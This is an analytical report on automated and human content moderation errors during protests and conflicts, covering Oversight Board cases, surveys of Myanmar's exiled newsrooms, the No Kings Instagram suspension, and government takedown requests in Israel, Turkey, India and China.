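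The Board found that the author had given enough context. The sentence was about China's financial policy in Hong Kong, and the Board's two translators had no doubt that the word referred to the state. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post.

Facebook's worry had some basis. Anti-Chinese feeling was reportedly rising, and a suspected arson attack on a Chinese-funded clothing factory in Yangon had left several Chinese people dead, injured or trapped. The company argued that an accumulation of insults "creates an environment where acts of violence are more likely to be tolerated". The international court later reasoned similarly about the army's pages. The argument is much stronger for a commander with 2.9 million followers whose troops are burning villages than for an activist explaining how to withhold taxes from those troops. The Board believed that the heightened care a company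 owes in a conflict should not lead it to remove posts by default, because wrongly removing posts and wrongly leaving them up can both do serious harm.

Burmese speakers disagreed about how rude the phrase was. Free Expression Myanmar, a rights group, told the Board that a schoolteacher might use *sout* to scold a child. Another commenter called it a misogynistic reference to female anatomy that Facebook should take down, but considered the rest of the post valid political opinion.

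The four reviewers may have agreed because they were all following the same default, so their agreement may be weaker evidence of a reliable label than engineers would normally assume. A classifier trained on their labels would learn the default too. The Board told Facebook to mark the post as non-violating in its training data, but any other posts labelled under the same default would still train the classifier to treat criticism of China as hatred. The Board also recommended that Facebook translate its internal guidance into the languages its reviewers work in.

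Facebook told Perrigo that it detected 99 per cent of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it. The tax post would have counted as a success on that measure, because Facebook removed it as hate speech and no one had reported it. The figure also leaves out hate speech that stayed up. If Facebook removed 1,000 of 10,000 hateful posts and had found 990 of the removed posts itself, it could truthfully report 99 per cent while leaving 9,000 up.

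### What 44 newsrooms reported

Most of Myanmar's independent news organisations went into exile after the coup and came to rely on social media to reach readers at home. The army's elections in December 2025 and January 2026 were widely condemned as a sham. Human Rights Myanmar's *The impact of digital platforms on Myanmar’s media during the 2025-6 elections*, published in May 2026, surveyed 44 of these outlets, all of which said platforms had deleted some of their journalism.

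| What outlets reported | Share of outlets |
|---|---|
| Deleted photographs | 76% |
| Deleted videos | 59% |
| Deleted text | 20% |
| Deleted reports about violence | 68% |
| Appealed against deletions | 88% |
| Found appeals entirely useless | 82% |

The examples resemble the errors over graphic footage from Gaza and Iran, but some are more unusual. Platforms deleted pictures of partly clothed refugee children, which editors had used to show conditions in displacement camps. They also deleted images of citizenship cards, presumably for privacy, which obstructed reporting on how officials had kept ethnic minorities off the voting lists. More than a quarter of the outlets lost news items featuring military officials because platforms treated them as impersonation. Three in ten reported copyright removals, which some blamed on false claims by supporters of the military.

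These percentages are shares of outlets, so a newsroom that lost one photograph all year counts the same as one that lost hundreds, and the survey cannot show what share of posts platforms deleted. The outlets were also not a random sample. Human Rights Myanmar gathered its findings through a project that helped news organisations facing digital attacks and restrictions, and those with the worst problems had the most reason to take part. Editors judged for themselves whether a deletion was unfair, and most could not tell whether software or a person had removed a post, because three-quarters received only generic notices.

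It is unclear from the survey whether the 82 per cent figure for appeals refers to all 44 outlets, which would be 36 outlets, or only to those that appealed, which would be about 32. An editor might also call an appeal "useless" if it succeeded only after the story was no longer news. Even so, the answers suggest that the system does not reliably correct its mistakes.

The same newsrooms complained about what platforms left up. Of the 44, 18 per cent had received death threats, 28 per cent had received threats of physical injury, and 69 per cent said threats grew worse as the elections approached. One editor received a message from someone who claimed to know where they lived and promised to kill them if they came back. A platform could therefore remove an outlet's photograph of an air strike under a rule on violence, yet leave up a real threat in the comments under the outlet's next post.

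### Who deleted the hateful posts?

Human Rights Myanmar also tested whether Facebook removed too little. Between August 2025 and July 2026, it found 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough for human rights law to permit or require a restriction. More than half attacked the Rohingya. The researchers watched each post for a month without intervening. By then, 132 had disappeared and 100 were still up.

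The researchers reported the remaining 100 posts as hateful speech, using ordinary accounts inside Myanmar. Facebook accepted three reports, rejected 89 and never answered eight. They appealed against every rejection and won 15 per cent of the appeals, or about 13. That left roughly 84 of the original 232 posts online, a little over a third.

The first month is the hardest part to interpret. Facebook shows the same notice whenever a post becomes unavailable, whatever the reason. Software may have removed the post, a moderator may have removed it after another user reported it, or the person who wrote it may have deleted it. Facebook might have removed nearly all of the 132 posts that disappeared, or far fewer. Following a similar number of harmless posts from comparable accounts would have helped estimate how many were deleted by the people who wrote them. If 20 of the harmless posts had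 also disappeared within a month, such deletions could plausibly explain about 20 of the 132. The estimate would still be rough, because people may be quicker to delete a post that has drawn angry replies.

Counting users' own deletions as moderation makes Facebook look better than it was, but the design also has a bias that makes it look worse. The researchers could find only posts that were already public, so the sample misses anything that software blocked or removed within minutes.

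The test's count of missed violations has two further limits. It leaves out the gravest incitement, because the researchers reported especially dangerous posts at once and excluded them. It also includes speech that the law allows but does not require states to restrict. Leaving up such a post is not clearly a failure by the human rights standard, though it is more likely to be one by Facebook's own rules, which are broader than the law. The test also cannot show whether Meta's worldwide cut in automated removal in early 2025 made matters worse, because the researchers had run no comparable test before the cut.

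The stronger evidence is that Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most of the rejected appeals after exactly 156 hours. It accepted reports at irregular times. This pattern may mean that software closed unread reports when they reached a deadline, as Meta's systems did with some of the complaints about "From the river to the sea". Reviewers working through cases in batches could also produce it, and only Meta has the records to show which happened.

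Posts that this process leaves up can contribute to harm outside Myanmar. In October 2026, attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two Facebook clips that seemed to show Rohingya youths insulting Malays went viral. One man in the clips said someone had misused his photograph to make them. Police believed the videos had triggered the attack, according to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026).

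The survey and the test suggest that Facebook was making both kinds of error in Burmese at the same time. They cannot show which was more common, because the survey covered journalism, the test covered hate speech, and neither used a random sample of everything posted.

### Why did half the views disappear?

Lost reach is even harder to explain than a deleted post. In another 2026 study, Human Rights Myanmar compared the Facebook audiences of 50 news outlets in January 2021, just before the coup, and around the elections. The outlets were publishing 18 per cent more posts, but their total views had fallen by 48 per cent, from 4.7 billion a month to 2.4 billion. An editor who saw a similar drop on her own page might well suspect that Facebook was demoting her work.

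The army, however, had spent the same five years making Facebook difficult, expensive and dangerous to use. It ordered telecommunications companies to block the platform after the coup and to double the price of data. Soldiers at checkpoints searched phones for signs that people had been reading independent news. In a separate report on internet blocking, Human Rights Myanmar found that the share of attempts to reach Facebook that failed because of blocking rose from 72 to 98 per cent in the run-up to the elections. Although the army was also blocking virtual private networks (VPNs), many people used them to get around the block on Facebook, so views fell much less than these figures suggest.

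Suppose an outlet gets half as many views per post as it did before the coup. The block may have cut off half its readers while Facebook shows posts to the rest as often as before, or every reader may still be able to connect while Facebook shows them the outlet's posts half as often. The outlet can't tell which happened from the view count on its page.

Views of independent media fell by 23 per cent and those of military-affiliated media by 76 per cent. Human Rights Myanmar concludes from such differences that algorithms alone did not cause the decline. The differences are only limited evidence for this, because a ranking system can also treat types of outlet differently. The organisation attributes the fall in views of military-affiliated media mainly to a public boycott, which fits the steep fall in shares and comments on those pages. But Facebook also banned media under the army's control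 after the coup, so moderation may explain some of the lost audience.

Comparing an outlet's readers in Myanmar with its readers abroad, who are not affected by the army's blocks, could help separate the causes. If the outlet's posts reached the same share of its followers in Thailand as before but a much smaller share in Myanmar, blocking, cost and fear would be the likelier explanations. If the share fell equally in both countries, a change in Facebook's ranking would become more plausible. Meta could make this comparison from its own records, but it does not publish the figures outside researchers would need.

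## Does the same thing happen in other countries and on other platforms?

Palestinians, Iranians and Burmese activists faced wrongful removals during wars or harsh repression, and in languages and dialects that Meta's reviewers and software often misread. Those conditions do not explain every case. On 17 October 2026 Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an English-speaking coalition that organises protests in the United States against President Donald Trump, in the middle of its national day of action.

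### The No Kings suspension

The coalition had planned the day to encourage early voting in the midterm elections, and its supporters held thousands of events. Its account went offline at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time and stayed offline for about 90 minutes, according to Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (2026). The public could then see the account again, but its administrators could not use it until they regained full access at 5:33 p.m., four hours after the suspension began.

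Just after 6 p.m. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, apologised and called the suspension an error. He said posting, sharing or commenting very frequently can trigger automated systems, and that this had happened to No Kings. The coalition replied that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours, as Legum reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (2026).

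The next day Stone said instead that Meta's security systems had detected a tool that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that resembled bot traffic. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) adds that an automated review found the mistake about an hour later. Stone's first statement came several hours after that review, so Meta's spokesman apparently did not yet know what had set off the system.

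The second explanation fits the coalition's account better, because a tool can read thousands of posts while its owner publishes almost nothing. Only Meta has the records that could confirm it. If it is right, the mistake did not come from a classifier misreading a slogan, and software that understood English better would not have prevented it. Organisers have good reason to read far more than usual on a day when supporters are posting from thousands of events. They will therefore tend to exceed a limit based on ordinary days when they most need their accounts.

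Meta needs to detect accounts that read many profiles quickly, since people who harvest personal data do this too. But it could have slowed or blocked the tool's requests and left the account online. Under the three-part test, Meta would have to show why that milder measure was not enough.

The coalition also received reports that posts about No Kings and early voting were inaccessible or seemed suppressed. A security system that suspended one account would not explain those reports. They are weaker evidence than the suspension, though, because Meta admits the suspension happened.

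It is unclear whether the suspension was political. Legum places it in a series of errors that affected Trump's critics. In September 2026, for example, Instagram suspended Albanian groups that were protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and Meta said it had disabled the accounts "by mistake". Legum asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings, but the company did not answer that question.

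Trump's supporters have had similar experiences. In January 2024 Instagram permanently suspended the account of AFPI, a pro-Trump policy institute, for supposed fraud and deception. It restored the account later that day, after conservatives objected, according to The Federalist's *Meta backtracks and blames system bug after nuking AFPI Instagram over fraud* (2024). The Federalist is a partisan conservative outlet, and Legum is a critic of Meta's ties to Trump. Neither set of complaints can show whether the software treats one side worse. Finding out would require knowing how many accounts behaved as the No Kings account did that day, and how many of them Instagram suspended.

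The same difficulty arose in Brazil that month, when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts before an election and Meta blamed technical errors. Wallace reports that Brazil's electoral prosecutors doubted this explanation because the errors varied by candidate. But the rival campaign also complained of unfair treatment.

On 20 October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on both countries. They said Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the No Kings error, and asked why the coalition was not in cross-check, the programme that gives selected accounts extra review. The statement is not a ruling and does not bind Meta. Its most useful criticism is that Meta still mostly cites totals such as the number of accounts removed, although the Board asked it after Brazil's 2022 election to develop public measures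 of how well it protects elections. Such totals can look better when Meta wrongly suspends an account.

### Protest cases from Colombia to Kurdistan

The Board's older cases show that the errors also extend across several of Meta's rules and kinds of system.

| Place | Rule | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Hate speech | Reviewers applied a list of slurs and did not refer the post for an exception |
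| Russia | Bullying | The rule let a critic of protesters get a reply removed over one word |
| Cuba | Hate speech | A classifier flagged the post and reviewers took its insults literally |
| Argentina | Hateful conduct | Software flagged one image and the reviewer saw only that image |
| Iraqi Kurdistan | Manipulated media | Software closed reports of a probable fake, and Meta labelled only some copies |

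The Colombian post was a 22-second video of a march in May 2021, which a regional news outlet had shared on Facebook. The marchers sang about a proposed tax reform and told President Iván Duque to stop being a *marica* on television. Colombians use the word to mean "dude" or "idiot", but it is also a slur against gay men and was on Facebook's list of banned slurs. Human reviewers removed the video.

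Facebook removed a video of marchers in Colombia singing a song that contained a slur against gay men. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombia protests*, the removal followed the hate speech rule, but Facebook should have kept the video up as newsworthy. Only a specialist team could make that exception, and only for posts that the first reviewers referred to it. They didn't refer this one. The Board accepted that the slur could harm gay men, but supported restoring the video because the marchers used the word once, in a song about something else. Matching words against a list cannot capture that distinction, and Facebook had no public criteria for when reviewers should refer such a post to the specialist team.

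The song was removed because of a slur list and the Colombian police cartoon because of a matching bank, so correcting one system would not have prevented the other removal.

In the "cowardly bot" case from Russia, the protester was answering someone who had called people at the January 2021 marches for Alexei Navalny mentally "slow", and some of them "morons". But Facebook's bullying rule let a private person get a negative claim about their character removed by reporting it, regardless of what that person had said first. Facebook decided the protester's appeal within four minutes. In *Pro-Navalny protests in Russia*, the Oversight Board found that Facebook had followed its rule, but that the rule restricted speech too much. The requirement that the target make the report was meant to spare harmless banter, and it probably does in a quarrel between neighbours, but in a political argument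 it gives each side a way to get the other's replies removed.

In a case from Cuba, software and then a human reviewer made the same mistake. In July 2022, near the first anniversary of nationwide protests, a news platform posted a video on Instagram in which a woman urged other women to take to the streets. She called Cuban men "rats" and "mares" for failing to defend people against repression. A week later, a classifier for hostile speech flagged the video, and a reviewer found that it broke the rule against comparing people to animals.

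Because the account was in cross-check, two more reviewers examined the video before Meta removed it. Both agreed with the first, and a fourth reviewer rejected the appeal. But the Oversight Board's *Call for women's protest in Cuba* (2023) found that the video was allowed, because the insults were a common way to call someone a coward and the speaker was criticising how men had behaved during particular events. Meta told the Board that its classifier uses only context within the post, not world events. Meta also sent Cuban posts to a general queue for Latin American Spanish, while posts from Venezuela and Central America had their own queue. Reviewers from elsewhere can take local insults literally, even in a language with hundreds of millions of speakers.

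Extra review did unintentionally help the woman, because a backlog delayed the final check by seven months. The video stayed up during the anniversary, and people played it more than 90,000 times.

A case from Argentina shows that Meta can also withhold relevant context from its reviewers. An Instagram user criticised the government in a political poem spread over several images in one post. Software flagged one image that contained two slurs, and Meta showed the reviewer only that image. According to the Oversight Board, the reviewer removed it, which left the poem incomplete and put a strike on the account. The Board's summary, *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, describes repeated wrongful removals from posts of this kind. A person who makes the final decision can still repeat the software's mistake if they see only what the software selected.

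The Kurdish case is different because it involved an election and a post that Meta left up without a label. Less than two weeks before the October 2024 vote in Iraqi Kurdistan, a media outlet linked to one ruling party shared a recording of two leaders of the other party supposedly planning to rig the result. Two users reported the post. Meta closed both reports without human review and used a classifier's score to reject an appeal. The post received about 200,000 views.

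Meta later labeled other posts with the same recording as possibly digitally created or altered, but did not label this one. It argued that automatic labels could end up on posts that exposed the recording as fake. The concern is reasonable, since software that matches copies ignores captions, but a label saying the recording may be fake does little damage to a post that makes the same point. The Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* rejected the argument and also objected that Meta did not offer the label in Sorani Kurdish, although Facebook is available in that language. Meta failed to extend a correct decision to a matching post in this case, after extending a wrong decision about a cartoon to every matching image in Colombia.

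### The posts that Meta left up in Britain

Platforms also miss violations in English-language posts. On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance workshop in Southport, in north-west England. False claims that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and from 30 July to 7 August rioters attacked police, mosques, and hotels housing asylum seekers.

The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) examined three Facebook posts from that week. One, from 31 July, urged people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where "migrants", "terrorists" and "scum" were living. Another showed a giant white man in a Union Jack shirt chasing Muslim men, with the time and place of a gathering in Newcastle. The third showed four Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a crying toddler past the Houses of Parliament. Users reported all three, but Meta's software classified them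 as within the rules and rejected the users' appeals. Nobody at Meta read the posts until the Board took up the cases.

Meta then admitted that the first post incited violence. The post was in English and contained no code words, so a shortage of training data is an unlikely excuse.

Meta defended the other two. It said that the picture of the giant man contained no threat or clear target, and that its policy protects political speech around protests even during disorder. Similar caution would have helped the Iranian cartoonist. The Board answered that the picture was a call to violence when combined with the meeting place and a hashtag that people had used to organise earlier riots. It blamed Meta's guidance, which has reviewers check for separate elements on a list and suits text better than images.

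The Board considered the Rabat factors and concluded that Meta should have removed all three posts. The case for removal is strongest for the call to burn buildings, which appeared a day after a crowd had attacked a mosque with bricks and petrol bombs. It is also fairly strong for the Newcastle picture, which showed rioters where to go next, even though fewer than 1,000 people saw it and the gathering was six days away. The picture of the toddler is a harder case. It portrayed Muslims as a menace but did not call for any action, and the Board did little to explain why a less severe measure, such as demotion, would have failed.

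Meta also reacted slowly. It did not declare the United Kingdom a temporary high-risk location until 6 August, a day before the riots ended, and it banned all calls to bring weapons to any place in the country only under that status. The Board wanted fixed criteria that would trigger crisis measures immediately. A faster trigger could cause many wrongful removals if it lowered classifier thresholds, as Meta did in October 2023. That risk is smaller with the Board's recommendation to send possible incitement to in-house reviewers, who would then advise the larger workforce.

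Meta said it had removed thousands of posts during the unrest, according to LBC's *Oversight Board overturns Facebook decision to leave up posts about summer riots*. This number shows that Meta was active, but judging how well it moderated would also require estimates of how many violations stayed up and how many of the removed posts were lawful.

Reports still went without human review more than a year later. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an AI-generated video of a Scottish councillor alongside a photograph of her at a protest against the far right. In the video, she seemed to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor and another person reported the video and appealed, but no human reviewed it before the Oversight Board intervened. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* ordered its removal as hate speech in September 2026. A minority of the Board disagreed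 because the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions, but the case for having a person review her complaint holds whichever side was right.

### What is known about other companies

The Southport rumours also spread on X. In an analysis cited by the Oversight Board, misinformation researcher Marc Owen Jones found that by 30 July, posts stating or speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, migrant, refugee or foreigner had appeared on users' screens at least 27 million times. Posts criticising the speculation had appeared more than 13 million times.

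X relies partly on Community Notes, corrections that users write and rate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined five prominent accounts that had spread false information about the attack. The accounts published 1,060 posts between 29 July and 5 August, and only one carried a note. The total presumably includes posts that needed no correction, so the share of false posts that went without a note is unknown.

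These figures do not show that Meta did better. Its fact-checkers labelled "several pieces of content" that gave a false name for the attacker, and Meta then showed those posts to fewer people, but the Board did not know what share of the false posts the fact-checkers had reviewed. The figures for X also concern false information, which a platform's rules may allow, and do not measure whether X wrongly removed posts by peaceful protesters.

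The tests of Twitch's filter, which relied too heavily on profanity, and of Bluesky's cautious system suggest that the technical causes are not unique to Meta. A platform that moderates as cautiously as Bluesky will probably remove fewer posts by protesters but leave up more threats against them. Neither test took place during unrest, however.

Meta appears most often in the record of protest cases, largely because it funds the Oversight Board, which can question it and publish the answers. The Board put 17 written questions to Meta about the Cuban video and 13 about the British riots, and Meta answered all of them. The public knows from those answers that the classifier did not take account of events in Cuba and that no person had read the British posts. When another company removes a protest video, its notice to the user may be the only explanation anyone outside the company sees. According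 to Wallace, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, reported in October 2026 that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.

Comparing platforms by their known errors would make the companies that disclose the most look worst. A platform that made 1,000 mistakes, 30 of them documented by an outside body, would look worse than one that made 5,000 that nobody documented. The Oversight Board's cases also don't show how often Meta errs, because the Board chooses them for their importance. They show that the errors occur in English, Spanish and Russian as well as in Arabic, Persian and Burmese, but not whether TikTok, YouTube, X or Telegram makes such errors more or less often.

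The video of the Colombian marchers' song could have provided a direct comparison between TikTok and Facebook, because it appeared on TikTok first. The Board could find out which word had led Facebook to remove the video and which reviewers had failed to refer it, but it had no authority to ask TikTok how its systems had handled the same 22-second video.

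## How do governments and organised users steer automated removal?

The errors in these cases came mostly from Meta's own rules, reviewers and software. Outsiders can also use a platform's moderation system to get posts removed, and the system may then remove lawful speech while working as designed. Governments have the most ways to do this, since they can issue orders, list organisations as terrorist and use reporting channels that ordinary users don't have.

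### Orders and requests

A government can order a platform to block a post that breaks national law. The platform usually hides the post only in that country, and the user or the platform can challenge the order in court. A government can also report the post as a breach of the platform's own rules, as any user might. If the platform agrees, it removes the post worldwide, and the public may never learn that a government reported it.

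In October 2025 Meta removed a Facebook group in which tens of thousands of people tracked sightings of immigration agents in Chicago. The removal followed a request from the US Justice Department, according to Free Press' *Tell Meta*, a petition that accuses the company of giving in to the Trump administration. Meta said the group had broken its rule against coordinating harm. Such a group could help residents avoid a raid or help someone attack an agent, so the removal may have been correct under that rule. The request is public because the attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced it.

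Meta's public report on local-law restrictions can also leave out removals that a government requested on legal grounds, because Meta checks reported posts against its own rules first. Suppose a ministry sends Meta a list of 1,000 posts that it considers illegal. Meta removes 900 for breaking its rules, blocks 20 in that country as illegal and leaves 80 up. The report would count only the 20.

One accepted request can also affect many posts that the government never mentioned. The best-documented example concerns music, not protest, and comes from the Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022). In January 2022, London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review all posts containing a new song by the rapper Chinx (OS), warning that it could provoke gang retaliation. Meta's specialists relied on what the police told them and decided that the lyrics contained a veiled threat. They removed a clip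 from a small music account and 52 posts from other accounts, then added the clip to a matching bank, which removed another 112 posts, bringing the total to 165. The strike against Chinx (OS) took his account over the limit for a permanent ban, and Meta later deleted it.

A reviewer who lacked the police's information restored the clip on appeal, but Meta removed it again after a second police request. Meta did not tell the user that the police were involved. The Board found too little evidence of a credible threat and overturned the removal. According to figures that the police later corrected, they sent platforms 992 such requests in a year, all about drill music, and these led to 879 removals.

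Police may know about a feud that no reviewer has heard of, so a company has reason to consider their removal requests. But reviewers can't easily check what police tell them. Meta's Oversight Board recommended that the company require officials to state which rule a post breaks and provide evidence.

### Israel's requests to Meta

Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, asks platforms to remove posts "voluntarily" under their own terms instead of seeking a court order (Human Rights Watch, 2021). The office reported in 2018 that platforms complied with 90 per cent of these requests. It put the figure at 92 per cent for 2023, according to The Intercept.

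In 2025, Drop Site News' *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts* used leaked Meta data to report that the company had complied with 94 per cent of Israel's removal requests since 7 October 2023. Meta had removed more than 90,000 posts, in an average of 30 seconds each, according to the report. The high compliance rate does not by itself show that Meta removed lawful speech, since Meta would also grant nearly all requests from a government that reported only clear violations.

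Drop Site News reports that every request Israel sent Meta after the attack used the same text, which cited both Israeli law and Meta's rules. The requests linked to an average of 15 items each and did not explain what was wrong with any of them. Meta normally has people review government requests, but whistleblowers said it made an exception for Israel and removed the posts without human review. Only 1.3 per cent of the requests concerned users in Israel, while more than half concerned users in Egypt, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. Israeli law does not ordinarily apply to an Egyptian writing in Cairo, but Meta's rules do, so they are more useful to a government that wants to silence critics abroad.

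The whistleblowers also said that Meta fed these removals back into its AI. This is plausible because Meta trains its classifiers on past decisions. If nobody had reviewed the posts, Meta would be training the classifiers on the Israeli government's judgement, and they could apply it to posts that Israel never reported. No published measurement shows the size of this effect. Drop Site News also estimates that Meta acted on 38.8 million additional posts as it expanded automated removal after October 2023, but the estimate does not separate out the actions that resulted from Israeli requests.

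Meta (2025) rejected the allegations, saying "We don't take content down simply because someone tells us to". It said it first checks whether a post breaks its rules and, if not, carries out a legal review and then human rights due diligence.

The requests continued during the 2026 war with Iran. Documents seen by The Intercept show that Israel asked Meta to remove posts mourning Ayatollah Khamenei, whom the US and Israel had killed on the first day, and some images of Iranian missile strikes. Other requests targeted posts expressing anger at an Israeli minister's storming of the Al-Aqsa Mosque. In some cases the State Attorney's Office cited only Meta's rules and did not claim that the post was illegal. Meta granted some requests, on grounds that remain unclear. According to an unnamed source, Meta had so far declined to impose a blanket ban on images of war damage in Israel.

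### The figures Meta promised

Outsiders could judge these claims better if Meta published how many requests it receives and what it does with them. The Oversight Board recommended this in 2021, in a case about an Instagram post on Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned founder of the Kurdish armed group PKK. BSR made a similar recommendation in 2022 and named Israel's State Attorney's Office.

Meta (2022) confirmed that it would report, for each country, how many requests it received, how many posts they covered, and how many of those posts it removed under its own rules, blocked under local law or left alone. For the ministry's list in the invented example, the figures would be 1 request, 1,000 posts covered, 900 removed, 20 blocked and 80 left alone, so the 900 removals would no longer be hidden.

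By December 2025 Meta was still developing a reliable way to record the requests. It said it would try to give a timetable in its regular updates on the Oversight Board. The next update, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), was published on 19 March. In its appendix, Meta marked the Öcalan recommendation "Complete" and ended reporting on it. Meta cited its reports on the European Union and Turkey and a collection of case studies as evidence, but none of these gives the promised count for Israel, India or the United States.

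### Whose supporters break the rules?

Meta's list of banned organisations also gives Israel an advantage. Meta lists Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a dangerous organisation, so a post that praises their missile launches can break its rules. No equivalent rule covers praise of the Israeli or American armed forces. Even if Meta treated both governments' requests alike, Israel could cite a rule against Iran's supporters that Iran could not cite against Israel's.

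Meta says American law sometimes requires it to remove posts about groups under sanctions. US law makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly provide "material support" to a foreign terrorist organisation. Support includes almost any kind of service, so a company that knowingly hosts a page run by Hamas might be breaking the law. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that the ban could cover training a listed group to pursue its aims peacefully. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a platform to close such groups' accounts.

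That advice does not justify removing everything their sympathisers write. The same ruling left people free to praise a listed group on their own initiative. If a Gaza resident can legally thank Hamas officials for repairing a road, Facebook can probably host her post legally too. Legal scholars cited by The Intercept find little or no basis in sanctions law for removing such posts. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that platforms had aided an Islamic State attack by failing to remove the group's content. The civil case did not decide what criminal law or sanctions require. Still, the law gives Meta a much stronger reason to ban a group's own accounts than to ban independent praise.

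The list can also affect posts about people who have died. Drop Site News reports that Jordana Cutler, Meta's policy director for Israel, told staff to look for posts mentioning Ghassan Kanafani, a Palestinian novelist who died in a car bombing in 1972. He had been a spokesman for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, which governments listed as terrorist about 25 years after his death. Admiring his novels in a post does not give him material support. In 2022 Meta agreed to review its practice of listing historical figures.

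Users cannot tell which removals the law requires and which are Meta's choice. BSR asked Meta to fund public research on where the line between the two should lie. Han (2022) noted in *Independent Report on 'Meta's Human Rights Impact in Israel and Palestine'* that this was the only recommendation Meta rejected outright. Meta answered that it relies on its own lawyers and does not fund legal guidance for other companies.

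### Organised reports and false copyright claims

People without official powers can try to get a post removed by reporting it many times. Activists often suspect this when a post disappears, but they can be wrong. The user who wrote the Burmese tax post, for example, wrongly suspected army informants of reporting it. Large numbers of reports don't guarantee removal. Meta left up the watermelon image with the slogan "From the river to the sea" despite hundreds of reports.

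One hostile report can be enough to get a post removed if a rule, even a bad one, already forbids it, as with the Khamenei cartoon. Nobody has shown that the user who reported the cartoon worked for the Iranian government or that the government organised reports. The alleged offers of bribes to moderators are also unproven.

Copyright complaints may be more effective, because the legal process favours quick removal. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform protects itself from liability by promptly removing material after a valid notice. If the user sends a counter-notice, the platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant goes to court, but by then a report about an election may be useless.

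The counter-notice must also include the user's name, address and telephone number, and the platform passes it to the claimant. This is a serious risk for Myanmar's exiled journalists, who already face death threats.

In the survey by Human Rights Myanmar, some exiled newsrooms blamed their copyright removals on false claims by the military's supporters. These newsrooms know their opponents, but the survey does not include the notices or identify the claimants. Some complaints may have been sincere, since a newsroom that uses a clip from army television is using someone else's footage. Whether that use is legal depends on its purpose and how the clip was used.

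### Blocking orders in Turkey and India

Governments can also act openly. In March 2025 Turkish police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's main rival, and mass protests followed. X said it objected to orders to block more than 700 accounts, including those of journalists, politicians and students. Politico reported that X had nevertheless suspended opposition accounts in Turkey, many run by student activists sharing protest locations. Meta said Turkey fined it for refusing to restrict posts that were in the public interest. Blocking an account also stops its owner's future posts, so such an order is hard to defend as the least intrusive measure.

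India's rules leave much more of the blocking to software. In May 2026 the chief justice called unemployed young people "cockroaches", and the backlash produced a satirical movement, the Cockroach Janata Party. It began as an Instagram page and later led nationwide protests against the education minister, according to *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026). After a protest on 20 July, its account became temporarily unavailable in India. The founder blamed Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and the fact-checking site Alt News linked government orders to a wave of Instagram restrictions that followed the protest. The education minister resigned on 25 July.

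India's new rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cut the deadline for obeying takedown orders from 36 hours to three and require platforms to automatically block identical copies of content that officials have flagged. Meta restricted 5.44 million items on Facebook and Instagram in India in the first half of the year, up from 41,400 in the previous six months, according to *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* by Zahra H.

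Meta said most of the restrictions came from automated compliance, so these figures do not mean that Indian officials sent 131 times as many orders. If one order names a video that 5,000 other people have uploaded, software can turn that order into 5,001 restrictions. The total also includes online gambling-style games, deepfakes and harassment, so it does not measure political censorship. The figures end before the July protest.

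Automatically removing copies still makes a bad order much more damaging. A reporter who reposts the banned video to question the ban can lose her post too. The three-hour deadline also leaves little time to check whether the order meets the three-part test. An order is hard to challenge when those affected don't know why their content was blocked, and Surya and Usmani reported in *Blocked, never told why* that some never found out.

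In October 2026, the Indian government also advised Meta to ensure that its recommendations did not disproportionately amplify a single viewpoint. During a protest, a platform could follow that advice by showing a popular movement's posts to fewer people. A count of restrictions would not include this change because no post would disappear.

### When censorship is the purpose

Governments in Turkey and India direct systems that companies built mainly for other purposes, whereas China requires platforms to build political censorship into their services. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites and checked which ones later disappeared. Censors concentrated on posts connected with protests and other collective action, even when those posts supported the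 government. Harsh criticism of leaders was not especially likely to be removed. Human censors did much of this work, and the rules have tightened since, but the finding shows that censors may care more about preventing collective action than about suppressing criticism.

WeChat, China's main messaging app, uses the matching technique to block political content. In *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), Knockel and colleagues at the Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, sent politically sensitive files between accounts registered outside China. The files arrived, but WeChat then blocked them when the researchers sent them between accounts registered in China. WeChat was using files sent by people abroad, without their knowledge, to add to its bank of banned files.

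Language models can extend this kind of censorship to posts that do not match any list or stored file. In 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flagged sensitive material, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. It is unknown who built the system, and the leak does not show how widely it was used.

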